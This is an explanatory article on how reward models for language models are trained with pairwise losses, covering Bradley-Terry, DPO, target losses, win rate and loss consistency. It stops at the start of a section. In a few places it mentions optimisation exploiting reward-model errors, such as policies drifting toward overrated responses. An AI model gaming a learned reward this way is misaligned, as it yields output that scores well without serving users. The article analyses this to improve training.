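# Do the Training Losses of Reward Models Preserve the Intended Objective?

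## Reward models and the losses that train them

A reward model is a learned function that assigns a numerical score to a response to a prompt, in place of a human judge. Developers use these scores to train a language model or to choose among its answers. Training takes far more judgments than people can supply, and nobody can write down a formula for how clear or helpful an answer is. So developers collect a limited number of human judgments, fit a reward model to them, and use it to score everything else. This procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

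Fitting a reward model means adjusting its parameters to minimize the training loss, which measures how badly the model's scores account for the recorded judgments. The developers' intended objective is good behaviour from the final system. A small loss is useful only so far as it leads to that behaviour, and several steps lie between the two.

The technique predates its use in language models. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) applied it to simulated robots and Atari games. They were interested in tasks where a person can recognise good behaviour but cannot specify it, such as a backflip. People watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one. A reward model fitted to their choices then supplied the reward during training. About an hour of human time was enough to train new behaviours of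 this kind.

### Why the judgments are comparisons

Developers more often ask judges which of two responses to the same prompt is better than ask them to mark each response out of five. A comparison doesn't require judges to share a numerical scale. People use such scales differently, so one judge's 3 is another's 4, and an average mark reflects the judges' habits as well as the quality of the response.

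Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, measured the difference between comparisons and ratings on 150 Chinese paintings. Fifteen experts, five for each of three genres, judged the paintings both ways. Agreement between experts (Kendall's W, which is 1 when all rankings coincide) was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings from 1 to 5. The experts made about twelve times as many comparisons as ratings, which could by itself make rankings more consistent, but Zhao and colleagues report that the gap remained when they equalised the counts. Paintings are quite different from chatbot answers, but *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) also reports higher agreement for comparisons of image captions, with eight raters who worked faster when they compared. Language models acting as judges seem to benefit too. In *MENLO* (2025), a study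 of response quality in 47 languages, they graded more accurately when they saw both responses than when they saw only one.

Comparisons also have drawbacks. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), which examines language models as evaluators, warns that judging answers side by side is more likely to bring out biases toward an answer's position or length, and that it can produce circular preferences, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. A comparison also doesn't measure how good either response is. Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the chosen answer is often only better than the alternative shown, and both may be wrong.

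### From a language model to a scorer

A language model computes a long list of numbers, called the hidden state, at each token (a word or part of one). Its last layer converts the hidden state into probabilities for the next token. To build a reward model, developers usually keep the network and add a small linear layer that turns the hidden state at the final token into a single number. This number is the score $r_\theta(x,y)$ for a prompt $x$ and a response $y$, where $\theta$ stands for all the parameters. The reward model therefore starts with what the language model has learned about text, and training on judgments only has to adjust it. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, trained reward models on one set of 80,000 comparisons, on another of 270,000, and on the two combined.

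Fitting scores to choices requires a rule that connects them. The standard rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each item $i$ a strength $p_i > 0$ and assumes that a judge prefers $i$ to $j$ with probability

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j}.$$

Strengths must be positive, whereas a network's output can be any number, so one writes $p_i = e^{r_i}$. Dividing top and bottom by $e^{r_i}$ then gives

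$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i}+e^{r_j}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}} = \sigma(r_i - r_j),$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. Elo ratings in chess work in much the same way: the gap between two players estimates the chance that one beats the other. Only the gap matters. Scores of 5 and 3 predict the same choices as scores of 102 and 100, and the developers can add any constant to all the scores for a prompt without changing a single prediction.

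The loss follows by maximum likelihood, the principle of choosing the parameters that make the recorded data most probable. Take $n$ comparisons, and in each write $y^c$ for the response the judge chose and $y^r$ for the one rejected. If the choices are independent given the scores, the model's probability for the whole record is the product of the individual probabilities $\sigma(r_\theta(x,y^c) - r_\theta(x,y^r))$. The logarithm turns the product into a sum and leaves the best $\theta$ where it was. Changing the sign turns the maximum into a minimum, and dividing by $n$ gives an average:

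$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x_k,y_k^c) - r_\theta(x_k,y_k^r)\big).$$

This is the logistic loss. For one pair with score difference $\Delta = r_\theta(x,y^c) - r_\theta(x,y^r)$ it equals $-\log\sigma(\Delta)$, or equivalently $\log(1+e^{-\Delta})$. Three values show its shape:

| Score difference $\Delta$ | Predicted probability of the judge's choice | Loss | Slope of the loss |
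|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.269 | 1.313 | −0.731 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 | −0.500 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.127 | −0.119 |

At a score difference of −1, the reward model has the pair in the wrong order, and the loss is larger than at 0 or 2. At 0 the two scores are equal and the loss is $\log 2$. At 2 the order is right and the loss is small but not zero. The slope of the loss determines how strongly training pushes the two scores apart, and it is about six times steeper at −1 than at 2. Because the slope never reaches zero, training still pushes the scores apart somewhat when a pair is already in the right order. Other pairwise losses use a different curve, and some reward models output a distribution of scores instead of a single number.

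### How developers use the scores

Best-of-N sampling is the simplest use. The language model writes $N$ responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the one with the highest score:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{j \in \{1,\dots,N\}} r_\theta(x, y_j).$$

Best-of-N sampling uses a reward model to choose among a language model's responses without changing the language model. Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models this way, drawing 16 candidates per prompt. In rejection sampling, a closely related method, developers keep the highest-scoring responses as examples for further training.

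Reinforcement learning does change the language model. Here it helps to treat the model as a policy, a probability distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$ over responses to a prompt. Training shifts probability toward responses with high scores. Left unchecked, the policy would drift toward responses unlike anything the judges saw, where high scores may simply be errors. Developers therefore hold it near a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the same language model as it stood before this stage of training, by maximising

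$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\theta(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big),$$

averaged over prompts. The second term is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of $\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they separate, and $\beta > 0$ sets the price of separation.

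This objective has an exact solution. Define

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r_\theta(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. A line of algebra turns the objective into $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi^*)$. The first part does not depend on $\pi$, and the second is largest, at zero, when $\pi = \pi^*$. So the best policy is the reference policy with each response reweighted by the exponential of its score. Suppose two responses are equally likely under the reference policy and no others are possible. If their scores differ by 2, the better-scored one ends up with probability 0.88 when $\beta = 1$ and 0.98 when $\beta = 0.5$. In practice the space of responses is far too large for anyone to compute $Z(x)$, and developers approach the solution by repeated sampling and updating, with algorithms such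 as proximal policy optimization (PPO).

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) turns the same formula around. Solving it for the score gives

$$r_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The awkward term $\beta\log Z(x)$ is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels in a difference of scores, and differences are all that the Bradley-Terry model contains. One can therefore put the log-ratio into the logistic loss and train the policy on the comparisons directly:

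$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^c\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^c\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y^r\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^r\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

The expectation is over the recorded comparisons. Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs no separate scorer and no sampling during training, but it still has an implicit reward model, whose score is $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. With $\beta = 0.1$, if training doubles the probability of the chosen response and halves that of the rejected one, the implicit score difference is $0.1 \times \log 4 \approx 0.14$, and the loss falls only from 0.693 to 0.626.

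### Where learned reward models remain in use

In mathematics and programming, a short program can often score responses by matching the final answer or running a set of tests. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) says that replacing the learned score with such a program removes a component that the model could exploit during training. *DéjàQ* (2026) states the same KL-regularised objective with a reward of 0 or 1 in place of the learned score. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, recommends a checkable reward wherever the task permits one and keeps learned reward models for open-ended helpfulness, which mostly can't be checked this way. The distinction between checkable rewards and learned reward models has become less sharp. According to *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), the field has moved on to partly checkable tasks, in which an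 imperfect verifier scores responses against a rubric that can cover taste and style as well as correctness. When that verifier is a language model, it serves the same function as a reward model, even if it was not trained on comparisons. Malik and colleagues also list uses of reward models outside reinforcement learning, including filtering training data and best-of-N sampling. Lambert observes that many teams new to RLHF use a ready-made reward model, or feedback from another AI system, to avoid the cost of collecting human preferences.

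### The chain of substitutions

Developers make four substitutions between the intended objective and the finished policy. Human judgments stand in for the objective, a training loss for the judgments, learned scores for the minimum of that loss, and a policy optimised on the scores for the intended behaviour. Each substitution can fail even if the others hold. For example, a company that wants accurate and clear medical explanations might compare two responses to a prompt asking why antibiotics will not cure a cold. One is short and correct, while the other is longer and warmer but includes the false claim that antibiotics shorten a cold by a day.

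A hurried judge may well choose the longer response. Lambert lists preferences for length and flattery among the known biases of preference data, along with undue weight on an answer's opening words. A training loss cannot determine whether judges, given the pairs they see and the time they have, prefer what the developers want, because it uses only the judges' choices.

The difficulty in turning judgments into a loss is the Bradley-Terry assumption. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) sets out the assumptions needed to derive the model for human annotators: every response has one fixed true value, each judge perceives that value with a personal bias, and the difference between a judge's biases on the two responses being compared follows a logistic distribution. A doctor who wants precision and a patient who wants reassurance do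 not obviously fit that description. It is therefore unclear what the scores would represent if the developers had unlimited comparisons and minimized the loss completely, and whether the scores would at least put the responses in the right order.

In practice, the number of comparisons is limited. Sun and colleagues contrast reward modelling with Chatbot Arena, a public site that ranks language models by votes on paired answers. The Arena compared 130 models in more than 1.7 million contests, an average of over 26,000 per model. A response in a reward model's training set typically appears in only one comparison, so its score must come almost entirely from its resemblance to other responses, as the network represents them. If the network has learned from a thousand other pairs to treat length as a sign of quality, the response with the false claim about antibiotics will score well even if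 the judge caught the error. Knowing the ideal result therefore doesn't tell us how much of it holds with limited data and a limited model.

The last link runs from scores to behaviour. Best-of-N and reinforcement learning both search for high scores, so they find responses that the reward model overrates as well as good ones. A scoring error has no effect if the policy would never write the response, but if the policy can easily learn to write it, such responses may come to dominate its answers. The question is how much of the intended objective is lost when the policy acts on the learned scores instead of the true ones. DPO merges this link with the previous one, because the same network provides the scores and acts as the policy. If that network generalises wrongly from the comparisons, the error directly changes what the system writes, and developers have no separate scorer to test beforehand.

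## What the learned scores are supposed to preserve

Suppose every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a true reward $r^*(x,y)$, a number that measures exactly how well the response serves the intended objective. How strictly the learned scores $r(x,y)$ must agree with the true reward depends on how they are used. A developer who picks the best of sixteen drafts needs the scores to rank the best draft first, but doesn't need to know how much better it is than the second. Training a policy on the scores requires stricter agreement. A target loss measures the kind of failure that matters for a given use. Developers usually can't compute it, so they minimise a training loss instead.

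The true reward is an assumption, since nobody observes it. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, doubt that a numerical true reward exists when comparisons are the only evidence for it. Most of the targets below still require one, and win rate is appealing largely because it doesn't.

### Five candidate targets

The formulas in this part are for a single prompt, and averaging over prompts gives the general case.

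The least demanding target is the order of the responses. Let $\phi_r(y,y')$ be 1 if $r$ scores $y$ above $y'$, 0 if it scores $y$ below $y'$, and ½ for a tie. Sriraman and Block measure errors of order by

$$\varepsilon_{\text{order}}(r) = \mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big|\phi_r(y,y') - \phi_{r^*}(y,y')\big|.$$

Without ties, this is the share of pairs that the scorer ranks in the wrong order. Each reversed pair has a loss of 1, however far apart the two responses really are.

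Reward differences are a stricter target. Write $e = r - r^*$ for the scoring error. If one draws the two responses independently from the reference policy, the mean squared error of the differences is

$$\varepsilon_{\text{diff}}(r) = \mathbb{E}\big[(e(y)-e(y'))^2\big] = 2\,\mathrm{Var}(e).$$

The more familiar mean squared error of the scores themselves, $\mathbb{E}[e^2] = \mathrm{Var}(e) + (\mathbb{E}[e])^2$, also charges for an average offset.

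One can also ask for the right preference probabilities. Let $\mu(y,y')$ be the probability that a judge prefers $y$ to $y'$. The target loss is then the average gap between this and the Bradley-Terry prediction:

$$\varepsilon_{\text{prob}}(r) = \mathbb{E}\big|\sigma(r(y)-r(y')) - \mu(y,y')\big|.$$

If judges follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, preference probabilities determine reward differences and vice versa, because $r^*(y)-r^*(y') = \log\frac{\mu}{1-\mu}$. But a small error in probability can correspond to a large error in reward. A scorer that gives a difference of 6 where the true difference is 12 is off by 6 in reward but by only 0.0025 in probability. Judges also may not follow the model. *Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025) notes that if people prefer A to B with probability 0.6 and B to C with probability 0.7, Bradley-Terry requires them to prefer A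 to C with probability 0.778. If the actual probability is different, no scores can reproduce all three probabilities.

The last two targets concern the policy that results from using the scores. The win rate of a policy $\pi$ against a baseline $\rho$ is

$$W_\rho(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\rho}\big[\mu(y,y')\big].$$

*Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) applies this formula to best-of-N and notes that the formula doesn't depend on the Bradley-Terry model. It only requires estimates of $\mu$ for the pairs that the two policies produce. Sriraman and Block replace $\mu$ with $\phi_{r^*}$, so the truly better response always wins.

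Expected true reward is $V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r^*(y)]$. In KL-regularised training the natural yardstick also includes the penalty:

$$J(\pi) = V(\pi) - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Let $\pi_r$ be the policy that is optimal for the learned scores and $\pi^*$ the one that is optimal for the true reward. The regret of acting on the learned scores is $J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_r)$. The algebra that solved the regularised objective showed that $J(\pi) = \beta\log Z - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi^*)$, so

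$$\text{Regret}(r) = \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_r\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

Selection involves no penalty, and regret is the true reward of the best candidate minus that of the chosen one. Sriraman and Block instead define regret as a shortfall in win rate relative to a comparison policy.

### Changes to the scores that do no harm

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives a general test of whether a kind of data is good enough for a given use. Even unlimited data usually fit many reward functions, which is harmless if they all lead to the same result in that use. The test therefore requires working out which changes to a reward function would leave the data the same and which would leave the result the same.

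Take a shift $c(x)$ that depends only on the prompt. As already noted, it changes no pairwise probability. It also leaves the optimum of KL-regularised training alone, because

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{(r(x,y)+c(x))/\beta} = e^{c(x)/\beta}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

and the factor $e^{c(x)/\beta}$, which is the same for every response, disappears when one rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. *Direct Preference Optimization* proves both facts, and *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) extends the second to a wider family of penalties. What comparisons fail to determine here, training doesn't need. Mean squared error, by contrast, charges for the shift.

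A strictly increasing transformation $m$ of the scores preserves their order, so best-of-N picks the same response. Sun and colleagues conclude that a reward model only has to recover some increasing transformation of the true reward. This is right for selection, but KL-regularised training multiplies the odds between two responses $y$ and $y'$ by $e^{(m(r(y))-m(r(y')))/\beta}$, which depends on the size of the gap between their scores. Tripling the scores has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by 3, so a developer can undo it by tuning $\beta$, but no single $\beta$ can undo a transformation that stretches some gaps more than others.

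| Change to the scores | Order and best-of-N choice | Reward differences and Bradley-Terry probabilities | KL-regularised optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a constant for each prompt | same | same | same |
| Multiply by a positive constant | same | different | different, unless $\beta$ changes in proportion |
| Apply any increasing function | same | generally different | generally different |

The learned scores affect win rate and expected true reward only through the policy. If the scores change but the method that uses them still produces the same policy, both metrics stay the same.

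KL-regularised training needs more than the correct order of responses because the policy is a lottery, a probability distribution over responses. Compare a policy that always gives the second-best of three responses with one that gives the best and the worst half the time each. With rewards (2, 1, 0), both average 1. With rewards (2, 1.9, 0), the order is the same, but the first policy averages 1.9 and the second still averages 1. As Skalse and colleagues recall from classical utility theory, preferences between lotteries determine the reward up to a positive scale factor and a constant shift.

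Comparisons can reveal the size of the gap between two options if judges err more often when the options are close. The frequency of errors then indicates the size of the gap, whereas comparisons from judges who never err reveal only the order. Skalse and colleagues warn that inferring the gap this way relies very heavily on the exact form of the noise in the judgments and on unlimited data.

Even the correct Bradley-Terry scores may not be the right thing to maximise. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, consider two responses that beat a reference answer with probabilities 0.99 and 0.999. Their scores differ by about 2.3, so with $\beta = 1$ training multiplies the odds in favour of the second by about 10. If the reference answer is already good, a reader would hardly notice the improvement, and a learned scorer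 probably can't detect it reliably. Wang and colleagues instead train on $\log\sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}})$, where $r_{\text{ref}}$ is the score of the reference answer. This keeps the order but reduces the factor to 1.01. Policies trained on the sum of these transformed scores for helpfulness and harmlessness did better than policies trained on the raw sum, at every penalty strength they tried.

Subtracting $r_{\text{ref}}$ is essential because it fixes the zero point of the scores before $\log\sigma$ is applied. Scores of 2 and 1 are equivalent under Bradley-Terry to scores of −1 and −2, since only the difference matters. But $\log\sigma$ is nonlinear, so after the transformation the first pair is 0.19 apart and the second is 0.81 apart.

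*InfAlign* (2024) removes the dependence on size by replacing each score with its rank among the reference policy's own responses, scaled between 0 and 1. Increasing transformations of the scores don't change this rank, so order is sufficient for KL-regularised training too. However, a large improvement and a tiny one count the same if they move a response past the same number of the reference policy's responses.

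### Three responses and two scorers

A small example shows how far the targets can disagree. A prompt has three possible responses with true rewards (2, 1, 0). The reference policy gives each a probability of one third, and $\beta = 1$. Scorer 1 assigns (6, 3, 0), which is three times the true rewards. Scorer 2 assigns (1.4, 1.6, 0), which is closer to the true rewards but reverses the order of the top two responses.

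The mean squared errors are $(4^2+2^2+0^2)/3 = 6.67$ for scorer 1 and $(0.6^2+0.6^2+0^2)/3 = 0.24$ for scorer 2. Scorer 1 orders all three pairs correctly, while scorer 2 orders only two correctly. Picking the highest-scored of the three gives a true reward of 2 with scorer 1 and 1 with scorer 2. Scorer 1 is therefore better for selection, and its large error doesn't matter for that purpose.

For KL-regularised training, take the exponential of each score and divide by the total. The true rewards give $(7.39, 2.72, 1)/11.11$, scorer 1 gives $(403.4, 20.1, 1)/424.5$ and scorer 2 gives $(4.06, 4.95, 1)/10.01$. The rest follows from the definitions:

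| Scores used | Policy | Average true reward | KL divergence | Objective $J$ | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True (2, 1, 0) | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | 1.575 | 0.266 | 1.309 | 0 |
| Scorer 1 (6, 3, 0) | 0.950, 0.047, 0.002 | 1.948 | 0.892 | 1.056 | 0.253 |
| Scorer 2 (1.4, 1.6, 0) | 0.405, 0.495, 0.100 | 1.305 | 0.154 | 1.151 | 0.158 |

Now scorer 2 is better, with a regret of 0.16 against scorer 1's 0.25, even though it favours the wrong response. Scorer 1 exaggerates the gaps between responses, which pushes the policy much further from the reference than the true rewards justify. The logistic loss ranks the two scorers the same way. If judges follow the Bradley-Terry model on the true rewards and see all three pairs equally often, scorer 1's expected loss is 0.30 above the minimum and scorer 2's is 0.07 above it.

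That verdict depends on $\beta$ and on the penalty weight used in training, though. If the developers value closeness to the reference policy half as much ($\beta = 0.5$), the regrets become 0.07 for scorer 1 and 0.32 for scorer 2. If they keep $\beta = 1$ in the objective but train on scorer 1 with a penalty weight of 3, they recover $\pi^*$ exactly, with zero regret. No penalty weight brings scorer 2's regret below about 0.15, because the swap remains.

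The table also shows that scorer 1's policy has the highest average true reward of the three. It falls behind on $J$ only because $J$ penalises distance from the reference policy. *Direct Preference Optimization* points out that this penalty keeps the answers varied as well as keeping the policy where the reward model is accurate. Variety may well be part of the intended objective, but the reward model's accuracy is not, and a developer who could see the true rewards would have no reason to penalise distance for its sake. Regret in $J$ is therefore the right measure of how well training achieved its own regularised goal, but only a partial measure of how good the answers are.

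### The argument for win rate

Zhang and Ranganath claim that the data themselves favour one of these many candidates. They ask which ways of grading a policy use only the information in the recorded comparisons, and they impose two conditions on a grade.

The first condition covers the simplest case, in which there is one prompt, the policy always writes $y$, and the baseline always writes $y'$. The grade must then be $h(\mu(y,y'))$ for some strictly increasing function $h$, so that a more preferred response gets a higher grade. The second condition is that grades average in proportion to frequency. If a policy behaves like $\pi_1$ 70% of the time and like $\pi_2$ the other 30%, its grade must be 0.7 times the grade of $\pi_1$ plus 0.3 times the grade of $\pi_2$. The same must hold for mixtures of prompts and mixtures of baselines.

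These conditions leave very little room. Any distribution over finitely many responses is a mixture of certainties, so the second condition breaks the grade into simple cases and the first condition settles each of them. The result is

$$\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\rho}\big[h(\mu(x,y,y'))\big].$$

With $h(p) = p$ this is the ordinary win rate, and other choices of $h$ give variants of it.

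Ranking accuracy fails the second condition because it weights pairs by how often they appear in a dataset, regardless of how often the policy writes them. The DPO loss fails for the same reason. Zhang and Ranganath describe a policy that has a low loss but a very low win rate, because it orders two recorded responses correctly but gives most of its probability to a third, much worse response that isn't in any recorded pair. Average reward does qualify as a special case if the Bradley-Terry model holds. With $h(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$, each term is $r^*(x,y) - r^*(x,y')$, and the baseline contributes only a constant. Under this model, all choices of $h$ and all baselines share the same unregularised optimum, which is to give the response with the highest reward.

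### What the argument leaves open

Calling win rate the only evaluation overstates the result, because $h$ is free and different choices of it can rank policies differently. Suppose policy A beats a baseline with probability 0.6 on every prompt, while policy B beats it with probability 0.99 on half the prompts and 0.15 on the other half. The ordinary win rate favours A, by 0.60 to 0.57, but the log-odds version favours B, by 1.43 to 0.41. The preference data give no basis for choosing between the two versions. With regularisation, they can lead to different policies even when Bradley-Terry holds. In the three-response example, maximising ordinary win rate against the reference policy leads to (0.40, 0.33, 0.27), while maximising the log-odds version leads to (0.67, 0.24, 0.09).

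The choice of $h$ made little difference in Zhang and Ranganath's experiments. They trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters on two datasets, with three choices of $h$ and four penalty weights, and no $h$ was best throughout. The final training loss, which they used to measure how well the optimisation had succeeded, predicted the win rate much better than the choice of $h$ did. This evidence comes from one small model, but it suggests that poor optimisation can hide the differences between targets.

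The baseline is also a choice, and it can change which reply is best. If judges prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, then A is the best reply to a baseline that always answers B, but B is the best reply to one that always answers C. Zhang and Ranganath allow for this by letting the baseline improve as well, which makes training a game between two policies. A developer still has to decide whether the outcome of that game is what users need.

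Averaging by frequency is a harder condition to accept because it rules out any grade based on the worst case. A policy that wins 99% of comparisons and gives dangerous advice in the rest scores higher than one that reliably wins 70%. Zhang and Ranganath's claim concerns what the preference data alone can support, and a special weight on danger comes from outside those data. But the intended objective includes things that developers know and the comparisons don't record.

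Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, give an example of why the importance of each improvement matters. Model A corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, an improvement worth 100 units, while model B improves the style on two others, worth 0.2 units each. B wins on two of the three prompts but is far worse overall. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm that sees only which response won can always find the best feasible model. The trade-offs behind the theorem do occur in training. During a DPO run in which the overall loss fell, 27% of the 100 validation examples they tracked ended with a higher loss than at the start.

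Whitfill and Slocum's theorem concerns data that record which response won each comparison but not how often it won, and Skalse and colleagues showed that these frequencies can reveal the size of a preference. Whitfill and Slocum have two answers. First, real datasets usually contain only one comparison per pair, so frequencies can't be observed. Second, frequency measures how *obvious* an improvement is. Nearly everyone prefers a response with a spelling mistake corrected, and nearly everyone prefers one with dangerous advice removed, so Bradley-Terry treats the two corrections as equally valuable. The second answer is stronger because collecting more comparisons doesn't solve this problem.

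A related problem arises when users' preferences differ. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) takes average utility across users as the target. Each user assigns a response a utility between 0 and 1 and prefers $y$ to $y'$ with probability $\sigma(b(u(y)-u(y')))$, where $b$ sets how consistently users choose the response with higher utility. Let $b = 5$, and suppose 60% of users value response A over B by 0.4 while 40% value B over A by 0.9. Then A wins $0.6\,\sigma(2) + 0.4\,\sigma(-4.5) = 53\%$ of comparisons, although B's average utility is higher by 0.12. This happens because the logistic curve flattens out, so the effect of a strong preference on the win rate is less than proportional to its strength.

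Gölz and colleagues measure the damage by distortion, the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility that a method achieves, in the worst case over populations. If each user supplies one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least

$$\frac{b}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-b}}{1-e^{-b}},$$

even with unlimited users and no KL constraint. At $b = 5$ this is about 2.5, so for some populations any method will reach only about 40% of the average utility that was available. Win rate is at least something that developers can estimate from comparisons. Average utility is closer to what most of them would say they want, and comparisons of this kind don't contain enough information to maximise it.

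## What pairwise losses recover with unlimited data and a flexible model

Comparisons contain only part of what developers would like to know, and the training loss can discard some of that part as well. The effect of the loss is easiest to see in an ideal case, with unlimited comparisons and a reward model flexible enough to fit any scores at all. For the least demanding target, the right order, the target loss is the share of judgments that the scores contradict. Gradient descent can't minimise this share, because a small change in the scores usually leaves it exactly the same. Developers therefore apply a curve $f$ to the score difference and minimise the average

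$$R_f(r) = \mathbb{E}\big[f\big(r(x,y^c) - r(x,y^r)\big)\big].$$

A training loss is consistent if driving it to its minimum also drives the target loss to its minimum. Duchi, Mackey and Jordan (2013), in *The Asymptotics of Ranking Algorithms*, state this for sequences of scorers $r_1, r_2, \dots$. If the training loss $R_f(r_n)$ approaches its minimum, the target loss of $r_n$ must approach its own minimum, whatever the distribution of judgments. The minimum target loss is rarely zero, because judges disagree. If 40% of them prefer the second of two responses, any order contradicts at least 40% of the judgments on that pair. Both minimums are taken over all scoring functions, but a real network can fit only some of these functions.

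### One pair and four losses

Take two responses A and B, let $p$ be the probability that a judge prefers A, and write $\Delta$ for A's score minus B's. Each vote for A adds $f(\Delta)$ to the loss and each vote for B adds $f(-\Delta)$, so the expected loss is

$$C(\Delta) = p\,f(\Delta) + (1-p)\,f(-\Delta).$$

For the logistic loss, the derivative of $C$ is $\sigma(\Delta) - p$. It is zero when $\sigma(\Delta) = p$, so $\Delta$ equals the log-odds $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. For the exponential loss $e^{-\Delta}$, setting the derivative to zero gives $(1-p)e^{\Delta} = p\,e^{-\Delta}$, so $e^{2\Delta} = \frac{p}{1-p}$ and $\Delta$ is half the log-odds.

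The squared loss $(1-\Delta)^2$ has a target difference of 1 for each vote for A and −1 for each vote for B, so the expected loss is smallest at the average target, $p - (1-p) = 2p-1$. For a vote for A, the hinge loss $\max(0, 1-\Delta)$ is zero once the difference reaches 1. Between −1 and 1 the expected hinge loss is $1 - (2p-1)\Delta$, so the minimum is at $\Delta = 1$ when $1/2 < p < 1$ and at $\Delta = -1$ when $0 < p < 1/2$.

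| Loss | Best $\Delta$ | At $p=0.6$ | At $p=0.95$ | Recovering $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, $\log(1+e^{-\Delta})$ | $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ | 0.405 | 2.944 | $\sigma(\Delta)$ |
| Exponential, $e^{-\Delta}$ | $\frac12\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ | 0.203 | 1.472 | $\sigma(2\Delta)$ |
| Squared, $(1-\Delta)^2$ | $2p-1$ | 0.2 | 0.9 | $(1+\Delta)/2$ |
| Hinge, $\max(0,1-\Delta)$ | sign of $2p-1$ | 1 | 1 | impossible |

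All four losses put A first in both columns. This follows because a convex loss gives $\Delta$ the right sign if it slopes downward at zero, a condition that *Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) takes from classification theory. At $\Delta = 0$ the slope of the expected loss is $(2p-1)f'(0)$. If $p$ exceeds one half and $f'(0)$ is negative, this slope is negative, so the minimum of the convex function $C$ must lie to the right of zero. Convexity isn't necessary, however. The Savage loss $1/(1+e^{\Delta})^2$ isn't convex, because it flattens out for badly misordered pairs, but its minimum is also at the log-odds.

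The losses differ in the magnitudes they preserve. Logistic scores retain the full log-odds. Exponential scores are half as large throughout, so a developer who trains a policy on them can get the same result by halving $\beta$. The squared loss still retains $p$, but it compresses strong preferences. Between the two columns, the log-odds grow by a factor of 7.3 and the squared-loss difference by only 4.5. Changing $\beta$ cannot undo this compression. The hinge loss preserves only which response the majority prefers.

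Consistency also does not determine how strongly a loss penalises a particular error. When judges split 60–40 on a pair, giving both items the same score raises the expected logistic loss only 0.02 above its minimum, compared with 0.49 for a 95–5 split. A scorer can therefore come very close to the minimum loss and still misorder many pairs on which judges are nearly evenly divided. Duchi and colleagues' stronger, uniform version of consistency requires that, for any tolerated excess in the target loss, a small enough excess in the training loss guarantees staying within that tolerance.

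The logistic loss still appears to be the usual choice for reward models. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) describes it as the default for pairwise data. *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) uses it to fit a separate reward model to each user's comparisons of behaviour trajectories, and *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) uses it for one of its model's several outputs. These three papers don't establish what the large laboratories use. Squared and hinge losses on comparisons are better known from methods that, like DPO, train the policy directly.

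### From separate pairs to a single score

The calculation above treats $\Delta$ as free for each pair, but a reward model assigns scores to responses, and the differences between them must add up:

$$r(A) - r(C) = \big(r(A)-r(B)\big) + \big(r(B)-r(C)\big).$$

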